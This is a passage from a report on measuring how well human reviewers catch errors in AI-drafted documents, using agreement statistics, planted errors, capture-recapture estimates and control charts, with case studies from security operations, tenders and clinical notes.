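|---|---|---|---|
| A: usable | 414 | 42 | 456 |
| A: rejected | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Total | 434 | 73 | 507 |

The unanimous usable rate is 414/507, or 81.7%. Raw agreement between the reviewers is the share of findings on which they made the same decision:

po = (414 + 31) / 507 = 0.8777, or 87.8%

(The average of the two reviewers' usable rates is also 87.8%, but only by coincidence.)

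Two people who usually say "usable" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. It assumes that each reviewer keeps their own overall rate but hands out decisions at random:

pe = (456/507 × 434/507) + (51/507 × 73/507) = 0.7844

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.8777 − 0.7844) / (1 − 0.7844) = 0.43

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests explaining kappa in terms of disagreements, which makes it easier to picture. The reviewers disagreed on 12.2% of findings, compared with the 21.6% expected from random decisions. Their disagreement rate was therefore 57% of the rate expected by chance, which gives the kappa of 0.43 (1 − 0.57).

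Gwet's AC1 has the same form but defines chance differently. If q is the average share of findings that the reviewers call usable, then:

pe = 2q(1 − q) = 2 × 0.8777 × 0.1223 = 0.2147

AC1 = (0.8777 − 0.2147) / (1 − 0.2147) = 0.84

AC1's chance term is never above 0.5 and shrinks as one category becomes more common, while kappa's grows, so the same 445 agreements give a kappa of 0.43 and an AC1 of 0.84. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, and here it makes up 88%. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the values of the two measures are not comparable, so a company that switches to AC1 shouldn't describe 0.84 with labels made for kappa, such as "almost perfect".

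Neither figure tells a quality manager directly what happens to bad suggestions. The agreement on rejections comes closer:

agreement on rejections = 2 × 31 / (51 + 73) = 50%

The same formula for usable findings gives 2 × 414 / (456 + 434) = 93%. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that raw agreement is a weighted average of these two figures, so the more common category dominates it. Reviewer B rejected 61% of the findings that Reviewer A rejected, while A rejected only 42% of those that B rejected. This is the most useful result for a release procedure because it suggests that whether a doubtful item gets through depends a lot on who reads it.

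All of these figures measure agreement between the two reviewers, while the 81.7% measures agreement between the AI and the reviewers. A high kappa does not imply a high usable rate. If both reviewers had rejected the same 90% of findings, kappa would have been 1 and the usable rate 10%.

The usable rate also depends on whose decisions count. It is 89.9% for Reviewer A, 85.6% for Reviewer B, and 93.9% if a favourable decision from either one is enough. Both reviewers accepted 75% unchanged. Someone quoting this study could therefore truthfully give a figure from 75% to 94%. Arvan and colleagues used the strict unanimous rule for their main result. They reported lower kappas when they grouped the decisions differently: 0.35 for accept, edit or reject, and 0.40 for accepted unchanged or not.

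#### What the reviewers disagreed about

Ninety-three findings were rejected by at least one reviewer. Of these, 33 had a weak source, such as a directory of doctors offered as a personal profile. Another 22 described an activity or an exaggerated claim instead of a completed impact, and 16 credited the researcher with too large a role. Eight had no source, eight were in the wrong category, four had a broken or mismatched link, and two were irrelevant. Many of these faults are matters of degree. The usable rate ranged from 96.7% for career history, where the facts are fairly plain, to 64.9% for community impact.

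*Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026) shows how far such judgements can shift a rate. Three emergency specialists applied the same ten-item checklist to the same 117 patient records. One would have reported that 0.9% of the catheters were unjustified, another 8.5% and the third 25.6%. Much of the difference came from one item, neurogenic bladder (loss of bladder control through nerve damage), which one specialist ticked for 44 patients and another for none. The specialists had not discussed the checklist beforehand. Before a company compares reviewers' agreement rates, it should have them all judge the same few drafts and settle what counts as an error.

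The study also shows that agreement varies with the unit being compared. Over 1,170 separate checklist decisions, one specialist's agreement with the senior specialist was 0.63 by kappa and 0.885 by AC1. For the overall verdict on each patient, agreement among all three was only 0.20 by kappa and 0.79 by AC1.

#### What the 81.7% leaves out

Arvan's reviewers added no findings. The agent deliberately proposed too many so that reviewers would mostly have to delete, but any impact it missed would not appear in the rates above. A separate test covered only web profiles, and counted only those that at least one search in the test found. The agent found 82% of these, the same as a person searching without AI. In another group, it found 76%, compared with 85% for a person using an AI chat assistant.

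Each reviewer took a median of 14 minutes per researcher to review a median of 44.5 findings, or about 19 seconds per finding. That may be enough time to open a web page and see whether it names the right person, but it is not much time to check whether a claim is exaggerated. Nobody independently checked the accepted findings. The time saved is uncertain because the 15 hours of manual work that the agent replaced is a staff estimate.

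### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 of them are wrong. To keep the example simple, reviewers either accept or reject each one and never edit for style.

| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Errors caught | Correct suggestions rejected | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 95% | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 47.5 on average |
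| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct suggestions | 96.1% | 20 | 19 | 30 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same agreement rate. The last row is probably the most realistic, and its 96.1% is slightly higher than the perfect reviewer's rate, although 30 errors reach the people who use the documents. If a company sets reviewers a target of, say, 97% agreement, it is in effect asking them to miss errors.

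The general formula shows why. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

agreement rate = 1 − (e × c) − ((1 − e) × f)

The log gives only the left side of the equation, the agreement rate. Infinitely many combinations of e, c and f produce 96.1%, so both careful and careless reviewers could have that rate.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI "judges" that check clinical notes. In its constructed example, clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe. One judge passes all 100, and another catches the five unsafe notes but also flags five safe ones, so both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. The paper also cites a study of a decision-support system for children's medicine. The AI judges in that study agreed with doctors when grading safety on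 a scale, but when asked to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers doctors considered unsafe. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore ask for the full two-by-two table, which a company can fill in only if it knows which suggestions were wrong.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to know is to plant the errors. An expert takes drafts that have already passed a thorough check and puts a known mistake into some of them. The company mixes them into the reviewer's normal queue and calculates:

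catch rate = planted errors that the reviewer corrects or rejects / all planted errors

false-alarm rate = correct suggestions that the reviewer rejects or changes as wrong / all correct suggestions

An edit counts as a catch only if it removes the error. If the draft gives the wrong torque, 25 Nm, a reviewer who changes "Tighten" to "Fasten" but leaves the number has missed the error. Rewording a correct sentence counts as a false alarm only if the reviewer thought the sentence was wrong.

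A planted error, such as a torque of 25 Nm, is dangerous if the reviewer misses it, so the software must block the release of any test draft. It seems fair to tell reviewers that the company plants errors, without saying when. They may then read more carefully, which would make the test less realistic but the documents safer.

The company needs to measure both the share of errors the AI finds and its false alarm rate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. But the test did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence could have scored well. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information from a paper. A test made up only of wrong numbers would not have revealed this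 weakness.

The types of error should resemble those the model actually makes. Alharbi tested AI reviewers by planting errors in conference papers, and those errors are a useful starting list. One type altered a number in one place, such as changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times, but left the original in the results. Others strengthened a claim beyond the evidence or reversed a conclusion. In a compliance report, the equivalents might be a discharge figure that differs from the laboratory's, a claim that discharges "met the limit in all twelve months" when there are only eleven results, and a statement that discharges "fell" when they rose.

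*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI checkers for clinical notes, planted one omission in each test note, whereas real notes often have several. On real notes, the same checkers produced far more detections and far more false alarms. The same could happen with human reviewers, so a catch rate from even realistic planted errors is better for comparing reviewers or months than for predicting exactly how many errors a company has released.

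If the planted errors are realistic, though, a company can turn the earlier formula around and estimate how often the AI is wrong:

e = (1 − agreement rate − f) / (c − f)

For the last reviewer in the table, this gives (1 − 0.961 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.05, the correct 5%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the test had measured that rate as 3% instead of 2%, the estimate would have been 2.4%. The agreement rate must also exclude style edits, or the formula will count them as errors.

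### Blind re-review of a sample

A company can also look for the model's real errors by having a second person review a random sample of its suggestions. The sample must include suggestions that the first reviewer accepted, because a company that investigates only the cases where reviewer and AI disagree will never find a mistake that both of them made. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a similar recommendation for AI judges.

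Suppose the fourth reviewer's company re-reviews 200 of the 961 accepted suggestions and finds that 6, or 3%, are wrong. At that rate, about 29 of the 961 would be wrong. The company also checks the 39 rejected suggestions and confirms that 20 were wrong. The estimated catch rate is then 20 / (20 + 29), or 41%, close to the true 40%.

The second reviewer should not see the first one's decisions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, so even experts are influenced by an answer they have already seen. The second reviewer will still miss some errors. If they catch only half of the errors among accepted suggestions, the true error rate among those suggestions is 6%, and the first reviewer's catch rate is about 26%.

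### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two people independently check the same document, the overlap between their lists of errors gives an idea of how many errors remain. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who in 1896 estimated the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who estimated waterfowl numbers in 1930. Software engineers later used it for inspections of documents and code.

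Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a long procedure and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so she may have found half of all the errors. Since she found 10, the total would be about 20. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, 12 × 10 / 6. Chapman's version reduces the bias when the counts are small:

estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 = 19.4

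Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of errors each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about three remain.

The uncertainty is large. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to estimate how many prediction markets concern a given subject, gives the variance:

variance = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))

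The variance for the two reviewers is 8.8, which gives a standard error of about 3 and a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 25 total errors. The reviewers have already found 16, so between zero and nine remain. That range is too wide to justify releasing the procedure, but it would be a good reason to arrange a third review.

The estimate also rests on several assumptions:

- Both reviewers read the same version, and nobody corrects it between the two readings.
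- Finding an error doesn't make the other reviewer more or less likely to find it.
- All errors are about equally easy to find.
- The reviewers agree on what is an error and on when two notes describe the same one.

The assumption that all errors are equally hard to find is the least realistic. Both reviewers will spot a missing unit, and both may miss the thread-locking compound if neither knows about vibration. Their lists then overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Showing both reviewers the same automatic flags has a similar effect. If one checks numbers and the other checks warnings, their lists overlap little and the estimate is too high. Webster and Kemp found that the standard formulas often underestimate the total even without these problems. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum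 for suitable results, which few companies will want to pay for on an ordinary work instruction.

The estimated number of bad findings can be too high when reviewers don't agree on what an error is. Of the 507 impact findings, one reviewer rejected 51 and the other rejected 73, with 31 in common. These counts give an estimated total of 119 bad findings, 26 more than the reviewers rejected between them. But many of their disagreements reflected different standards, so those 26 may not exist.

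Chapman's formula can also produce a number when there is no useful information. In the worked example in *Context Engineering* (2026), one reviewer found no errors, the other found 12, and the formula gave a total of 12, which would mean none were left. The company still doesn't know how many errors are left, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence about how good the other one is.

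### How much 18 out of 20 proves

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 90%, but with so few errors luck plays a large part. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, gives Wilson's formula for a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 70% to 97%. The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an impossible upper limit of 103%. For very small samples, NIST also describes an exact method, which gives a slightly wider range here, about 68% to 99%.

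A company that requires a catch rate of at least 80% therefore couldn't tell from this test whether the reviewer meets it. If the reviewer caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the range would be 83% to 94%, and the company could conclude that the reviewer meets the minimum. Few reviewers will work through 100 planted errors in a month, but the company can combine results over a year, or across reviewers if it wants to judge the procedure rather than a person.

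The re-review example is just as uncertain. Six errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true error rate between 1.4% and 6.4%, so the true catch rate, estimated at 41%, could be between 25% and 60%.

These ranges assume that every result is independent. Twenty errors in two drafts provide much less information than 20 errors in 20 drafts, because a single cause, such as a tired reviewer, can affect many results in the same draft. Çetin and Danış resampled whole patients when they calculated their intervals, so that the ten decisions about each patient stayed together. A company can resample whole documents in the same way.

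### Watching the rate over time

An agreement rate will go up and down from week to week even if nothing has changed. A control chart helps a company decide which movements to investigate. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* describes the version for proportions, which plots each week's rate with a centre line at the long-run average, p̄, and limits at:

p̄ ± 3 √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

If reviewers accept 90% of suggestions on average and decide on 400 a week, the control limits are 85.5% and 94.5%. A weekly rate of 87% is within the normal range, but 84% is below the lower limit and needs an explanation. With 100 suggestions a week, the limits widen to 81% and 99%. The company can calculate the limits from its own past data or set the centre line at a fixed standard.

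Each type of document needs its own chart. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of suggestions in work instructions and 70% in compliance reports. If each type supplies half of 1,000 suggestions, the combined rate is 82.5%. In a week when work instructions supply 80% of the suggestions, the combined rate rises to 90%, above the upper limit of about 86%, although the rate for each type hasn't changed.

The company should also track each model version separately, because combining versions would hide any change in an average. When the vendor releases a new version, the company should plot the first few weeks against the old limits to see whether the rate has moved, and then calculate new limits. The limits may be too narrow if suggestions in the same document tend to be accepted or rejected together. In that case, the company can plot the share of whole documents accepted instead.

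A control chart is slow to detect small changes. If the weekly rate in the first example falls from 90% to 88.5% and stays there, it will cross the lower limit in only about 3% of weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls instead:

S(this week) = the larger of 0 and S(last week) + (p̄ − this week's rate − k)

Here k is a small allowance for normal variation. With k at 0.75 percentage points, the fall adds about 0.75 points a week to S, which would reach an alarm level of 6 points after roughly eight weeks. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on cases picked for audit.

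#### What a rise or fall means

The agreement rate can change because of the drafts, the documents or the reviewers, so the company should interpret it together with the results from planted errors.

| Agreement rate | Results from planted errors | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Catch rate steady | Better drafts or easier documents | Model version, mix of documents |
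| Rises | Catch rate falls | Less careful review | Time per draft, number of drafts per reviewer |
| Falls | Catch rate steady | Worse drafts, or a changed template or specification | Severe corrections by type |
| Falls | Catch rate rises | More careful review | Whether earlier releases contain the same errors |
| Falls | False-alarm rate rises | Reviewers are enforcing personal preferences | Reasons given for rejections |

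Agreement rates depend on the reviewers' circumstances. According to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in medical software, and earlier studies linked the rate to workload, repeated exposure and screen design. If a company makes "accept" the default button, its agreement rate may well rise immediately.

Managers can also raise the agreement rate. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the healthcare provider Penda found that its clinicians often left the AI tool's most serious alerts unresolved. After Penda coached them and showed each one how they compared with colleagues, they began to resolve more of the alerts. This was probably an improvement, because Penda had already reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. But coaching and comparisons would also make people accept bad suggestions, and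 that would raise the agreement rate too.

To tell whether the AI or the reviewers have changed, a company can keep a fixed set of old drafts with known errors and have reviewers judge some of them again from time to time. If reviewers accept more of the errors than before, the change is in the reviewers, since the drafts are the same. People remember drafts, so the set should be large enough that nobody sees the same one twice in a year. The company also needs to plant errors in current documents, because old drafts don't test how well reviewers handle a new product or a new model's mistakes.

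The catch rate could have its own control chart, but the chart would rarely signal a problem. With 20 planted errors a month and an average catch rate of 90%, the lower limit is 70%, so a reviewer would have to miss seven errors in one month to fall below it. Most companies will find it more practical to calculate the catch rate quarterly and to immediately investigate every missed error that could have injured someone.

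## What edit records from working systems show

A system in daily use rarely shows which AI suggestions were wrong, but it does keep the AI's draft and the version that somebody signed. Researchers have compared the two for security tickets, a tender and clinical notes, and have studied AI assistance with patient messages and grant applications. None of these is a work instruction, so the percentages from these studies are not forecasts for a factory. They are more useful as evidence of how people treat drafts in real work.

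### Security tickets

The most detailed record comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two doctoral students spent 14 months as analysts in a large university's security operations centre, where staff investigate alerts about possible break-ins, and built an AI assistant for their colleagues. For each alert, the assistant searches the centre's logs and outside databases, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst files the final report and is responsible for it. The researchers compared the draft and final reports for 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026.

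The median ticket scored 96.7% on the study's similarity score, and the mean was 85.5%. The tickets fall into two groups, with 59 scoring at least 95% and 28 scoring below 75%, often close to the 50% that a report written from scratch would get. The median falls in the larger group and suggests that analysts typically changed a few words, but it doesn't describe the smaller group. Counts of how analysts used the drafts give a clearer picture. Analysts reused 35 drafts verbatim, used 63 in part and wrote 10 reports from scratch. If each draft counts as one suggestion, the agreement rate is 32% and the usable rate is 91%.

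The score also makes the drafts look better than they are, because the software gives the maximum score whenever every word of one text also appears in the other. An analyst could delete half a draft without lowering its score, so the 96.7% does not measure draft retention in the sense used in the previous section.

What analysts most often deleted was the recommended action. On 34 tickets they removed it and recommended doing nothing.

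| AI's verdict on the alert | Tickets | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 |

The study reports that analysts kept the recommendation on 69% of tickets, but that includes the 38 benign alerts, for which the AI had recommended no action, so there was nothing to delete. On the other 70 tickets, analysts deleted the recommendation almost half the time.

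Local knowledge explains many of these deletions. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 "uncertain" alerts as benign, and in 15 of those 26 a computer was using a tunnelling service to accept connections from outside. That looks suspicious in isolation, but university students run their own devices and often do this, a fact missing from every database available to the assistant.

It is harder to say whether the analysts were right, because nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently and the analysts had seen the AI's reasoning before they decided. The analysts never added an action or made one stronger, so every change to a recommendation meant less work. Most of these changes were probably justified, since most alerts are harmless, but a missed break-in would have produced the same log entry. On seven tickets, the AI called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers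 considered one of these a clear AI error and the other six matters of judgement.

#### Evidence the analyst could see

In the first four weeks, analysts used the assistant for only three tickets. It described the results of its database searches in words, and analysts would not accept them even though they were correct. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand.

On 28 May the researchers added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 95 of the next 105 reports, and by the last four weeks on record they were using the assistant for 48% of the centre's tickets. The median similarity score rose from 50% to 96.7%, but the starting figure is based on only three tickets. The researchers also revised the standard prompt in July, and the analysts were gaining experience, so the improvement can't be attributed to the screenshots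 alone.

Screenshots helped because the model could only write text, so it could invent a search result but not an image of the database page. For the motor instruction, the equivalent would be an image of the relevant torque specification row beside the step that uses it. The reviewer could then compare the two numbers without opening another file.

Such evidence can still mislead if it is genuine but irrelevant. In the one clear error, the alert's background notes linked to a real page about a known piece of malware. The assistant looked the malware up and reported it as though someone had found it on the computer, although nothing connected the two. Similarly, a reviewer could see an authentic torque value for the wrong bolt.

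Drafts also scored higher when they suited the reader's taste. Analysts could write their own prompts, and the 55 tickets that used a personal prompt had a median score of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% for the 38 that used the original prompt. Personal prompts could also change how the assistant investigated, but the researchers' July revision changed only the layout, and the 15 tickets that used it had a median of 94.2%. A vendor could probably raise a customer's agreement rate by learning the house style, even if technical details such as torque values became no more accurate.

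All of these figures come from voluntary use of the assistant. Managers offered it only to experienced analysts, who chose which alerts to give it, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. They may have done the awkward cases without it. The usable rate would probably be lower if an organisation required its staff to use the assistant for everything. The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% is also uncertain, because it depends on the same three people's memory of how long tickets used to take.

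### A tender that kept little of its draft

The form-filling case from *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* was a tender, a company's bid for a public contract, and 7.9% of the AI's answer text survived. The median answer kept 1.2% of its draft, and none of the 44 answers kept more than half. The pricing answers kept nothing because the system had left placeholders for a person to fill in. Most of the surviving text was technical description, such as how the product exports its monitoring data.

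Some of the gap between 96.7% and 7.9% comes from the studies' different measures. The tender study appears to count long runs of identical words, so a thoroughly reworded answer scores near zero, though it would score 50% or more on the security study's scale. The amount of editing also differed, since security analysts filed a third of their drafts verbatim and the tender's editor used no answer verbatim.

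A security report records evidence for colleagues, who mainly need it to be correct and in the usual order, whereas a tender has to persuade a buyer and commits the company to whatever it promises. A company would be unwise to let a drafting tool decide the price or which partners to name. Security work is also more repetitive, because the same alert patterns return every week, while each tender has different questions. The researchers also had months to fit the assistant's reports to the centre's habits.

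Low retention doesn't necessarily mean poor writing, either. For another tender, the same researchers had a language model compare the system's answers with those that staff had written without it. The model judged the system's answer at least as good in 40 of 55 sections. It also listed 70 shortcomings, 68% of which concerned information missing from the system's sources, such as a request that the company had made to the buyer about confidentiality. The 40 of 55 result deserves some caution because the developer was evaluating its own system and used a model as the judge. The finding about missing information is more convincing because the researchers searched the sources for it.

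A controlled document may contain both repetitive text and text that takes judgement. The torque steps in the motor instruction are repetitive and come from a specification, so their retention should be closer to that of security reports. The paragraph in the compliance report that explains why the laboratory has no twelfth result is more like a tender, because it takes judgement and the facts may not be written down. It would make sense to report retention separately for each type of passage.

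### Clinical notes

Most published edit data comes from medicine, where "ambient" AI tools listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used the tool for 7,545 notes, but because of technical problems the vendor could supply edit data for only 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in those notes and left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unedited.

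The vendor divided the number of word edits by the length of the final note, so the 9.0% doesn't mean that 91% of the draft was kept. If a doctor adds 30 words to a 100-word draft and changes nothing else, the measure gives 23%, although the doctor kept the whole draft.

The physicians also rated 356 of their own drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% and invented statements in 11.5%, and they rated 19 drafts (5.3%) as containing an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. In one, the AI had wrongly written that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the 143 unedited notes were typical, seven or eight of them would have contained an error that serious. But physicians may have left those notes unedited because they were better than average. The study didn't match the ratings with the edits, so the number of serious errors in the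 unedited notes is unknown.

#### Differences between physicians

The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. Specialty explains part of this range. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine, though the second figure comes from only 21 notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a similar spread in a larger group, where 28 clinicians (13.5%) made very large changes, probably restructuring whole drafts, and four (1.9%) changed practically nothing in any section.

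An organisation-wide average would hide those four people. They may have received excellent drafts, or they may not have been reading them. A company with a few reviewers like this should probably test them with planted errors before testing anyone else.

#### What clinicians change

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the content of edits that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, had made to 200 notes, and sorted the changes into 713 groups. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the groups, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of tone or certainty appeared in only 7.2%. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

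This suggests that clinicians edit mostly for substance. The sample contains only edited notes, though, so it can't show how often drafts need such changes. The researchers also didn't check whether the draft or the clinician was right. It was hard to decide what each edit was about, and the eight people who sorted the edits reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.57.

Adding or removing hedging words such as "likely" and "possibly" often changes the meaning of a document as well as its style. If a doctor changes "due to" into "likely due to", the next doctor may keep looking for another cause. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts and final versions of 62,811 note sections, looking mainly at passages that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections the rewording introduced hedging where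 there had been none, and in 3,135 it removed all the hedging. The researchers conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain.

The tendency is weaker than those counts suggest. The reworded passages were also 43% longer than the originals, so they had more room for hedges. Hedging terms rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. The word list also includes "or" and "if", and swaps between those two are among the most common changes. Clinicians' most frequent swap, from "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), does fit the researchers' conclusion.

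Security analysts did the opposite, deleting the AI's stated uncertainty from 26 of their 108 reports. The two findings are consistent because the security assistant was often too cautious for its setting, while doctors complained that their tool turned suspicions into firm diagnoses. A company therefore can't take added or removed caution alone as a sign of careful review. In the compliance report, changing "in all twelve months" to "in the eleven months with results" weakens the claim and corrects an error, but adding "generally" to a claim the records fully support only makes it vaguer.

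#### Why they change it

The same group at Irvine interviewed 30 clinicians about their reasons for editing AI-drafted notes (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. These are numbers of clinicians, not edits, so they may be consistent with the edit counts, in which style was rare. A doctor may also tidy the wording while fixing a dose.

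Twenty-five clinicians mentioned billing, legal or evidence standards. A specialist explained that doctors write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection. A neurosurgeon adds how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has had, because insurers require it before approving an operation. These edits are neither error corrections in the usual sense nor matters of personal taste. Work instructions have similar edits, for example when a customer's contract requires a particular warning.

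### How many errors review removes

Edit records show that reviewers changed a document, but not whether the changes made it more accurate. To find that out, someone has to compare each version with the truth. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, states that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They are percentages of notes with at least one such error, not percentages of errors.

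That study examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software transcribed the speech, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers listened to the recordings to establish what each doctor had said.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
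| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's sign-off | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists therefore reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and doctors roughly halved what was left. Most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% came from a specialist whose whole job was to correct the text, rather than from sign-off. A company that has one busy engineer approve AI drafts does not have such a specialist.

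The software also made different kinds of mistakes than a language model does. It wrote "cereal" for "serial" and "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 d". A reader can often recognise such errors as nonsense without hearing the recording, but can't detect a wrong but plausible torque from the text alone. The study is good evidence that review can remove errors from machine-written text, but the 91% is probably too high for generative AI.

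### When correcting costs more than writing

A draft may not be worth having if correcting it takes longer than writing the text, even if review removes most errors. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this for replies to patients' messages. The Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, mostly to train models. They then compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing a draft. They counted a draft sentence with no counterpart in the clinician's reply as a deletion, and a sentence missing from the draft as an addition.

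By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. This is an estimate based on similarity, because nobody edited the drafts. It combines two different figures. With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's draft contained about 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of the draft matched anything in the clinician's reply. Deleting a surplus sentence usually takes less time than writing a missing one, but the measure counts them equally.

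The researchers also asked three clinicians to answer the same 40 messages. Using one clinician's reply as another's draft would have reduced editing by only 24%, so a competent colleague's reply looked about as unsuitable as the AI's. Much of the mismatch must therefore come from differences between clinicians, and a clinician who saw a reasonable draft might well accept it even if they would have written something else.

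Some gaps look more like real faults. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Correcting that draft meant discarding its premise rather than editing its sentences.

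Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on short messages. He thinks editing 75% of a draft may take a doctor longer than writing a reply from scratch, and guesses that edits need to fall below 30% for a substantial benefit. These are one experienced user's impressions, and Dartmouth leaves measuring editing time to future work. The models it tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

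A threshold based on edits also leaves out the time spent checking correct text. A reviewer who changes nothing in the motor instruction still has to compare six steps with the drawing and the specification. For a short document, that could take as long as writing it from a template. If the company counts only the minutes spent typing corrections, reviewers who don't check will appear to save the most time.

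### Reports that tell the reviewer what to skip

AI can also save time by pointing reviewers to the items that need attention. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in Portugal, where a public programme had received about 80,000 applications for refunds on home improvements such as solar panels and new windows. GPT-4o reads the supporting documents, and the software compares them with the claim. If an invoice and the claim both give €1,254, the software marks the item "No Verification Needed". If they differ, it marks the item for a manual check.

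In a test on 200 applications, 88% of the results were accurate, and reviewers could have skipped the manual check for about 76% of the items. That 76% includes some wrong results whose mistakes were obvious at a glance. Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20% after the system went into use.

The most dangerous result is a false match, because the reviewer then has no prompt to check the item. Marques and colleagues found few of these, but the test covered about 35 items per application, which would make 2.8 million items for the whole programme. If the system wrongly cleared one item in 1,000, nobody would look at 2,800 real discrepancies. The researchers also report that the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. They may be right, but someone who receives money because of a bad invoice has no reason to appeal.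 Regularly checking a sample of cleared items by hand would provide better evidence.

Reviewers differed in how much they trusted the system. Those who had helped develop it liked it, and many experienced reviewers who started using it later estimated time savings of up to 40%. Others lost confidence after seeing errors, although these were typically minor mistakes or false alerts. Reviewers have to accept some labels without rechecking them to save time, but they will miss false matches if they trust every label.

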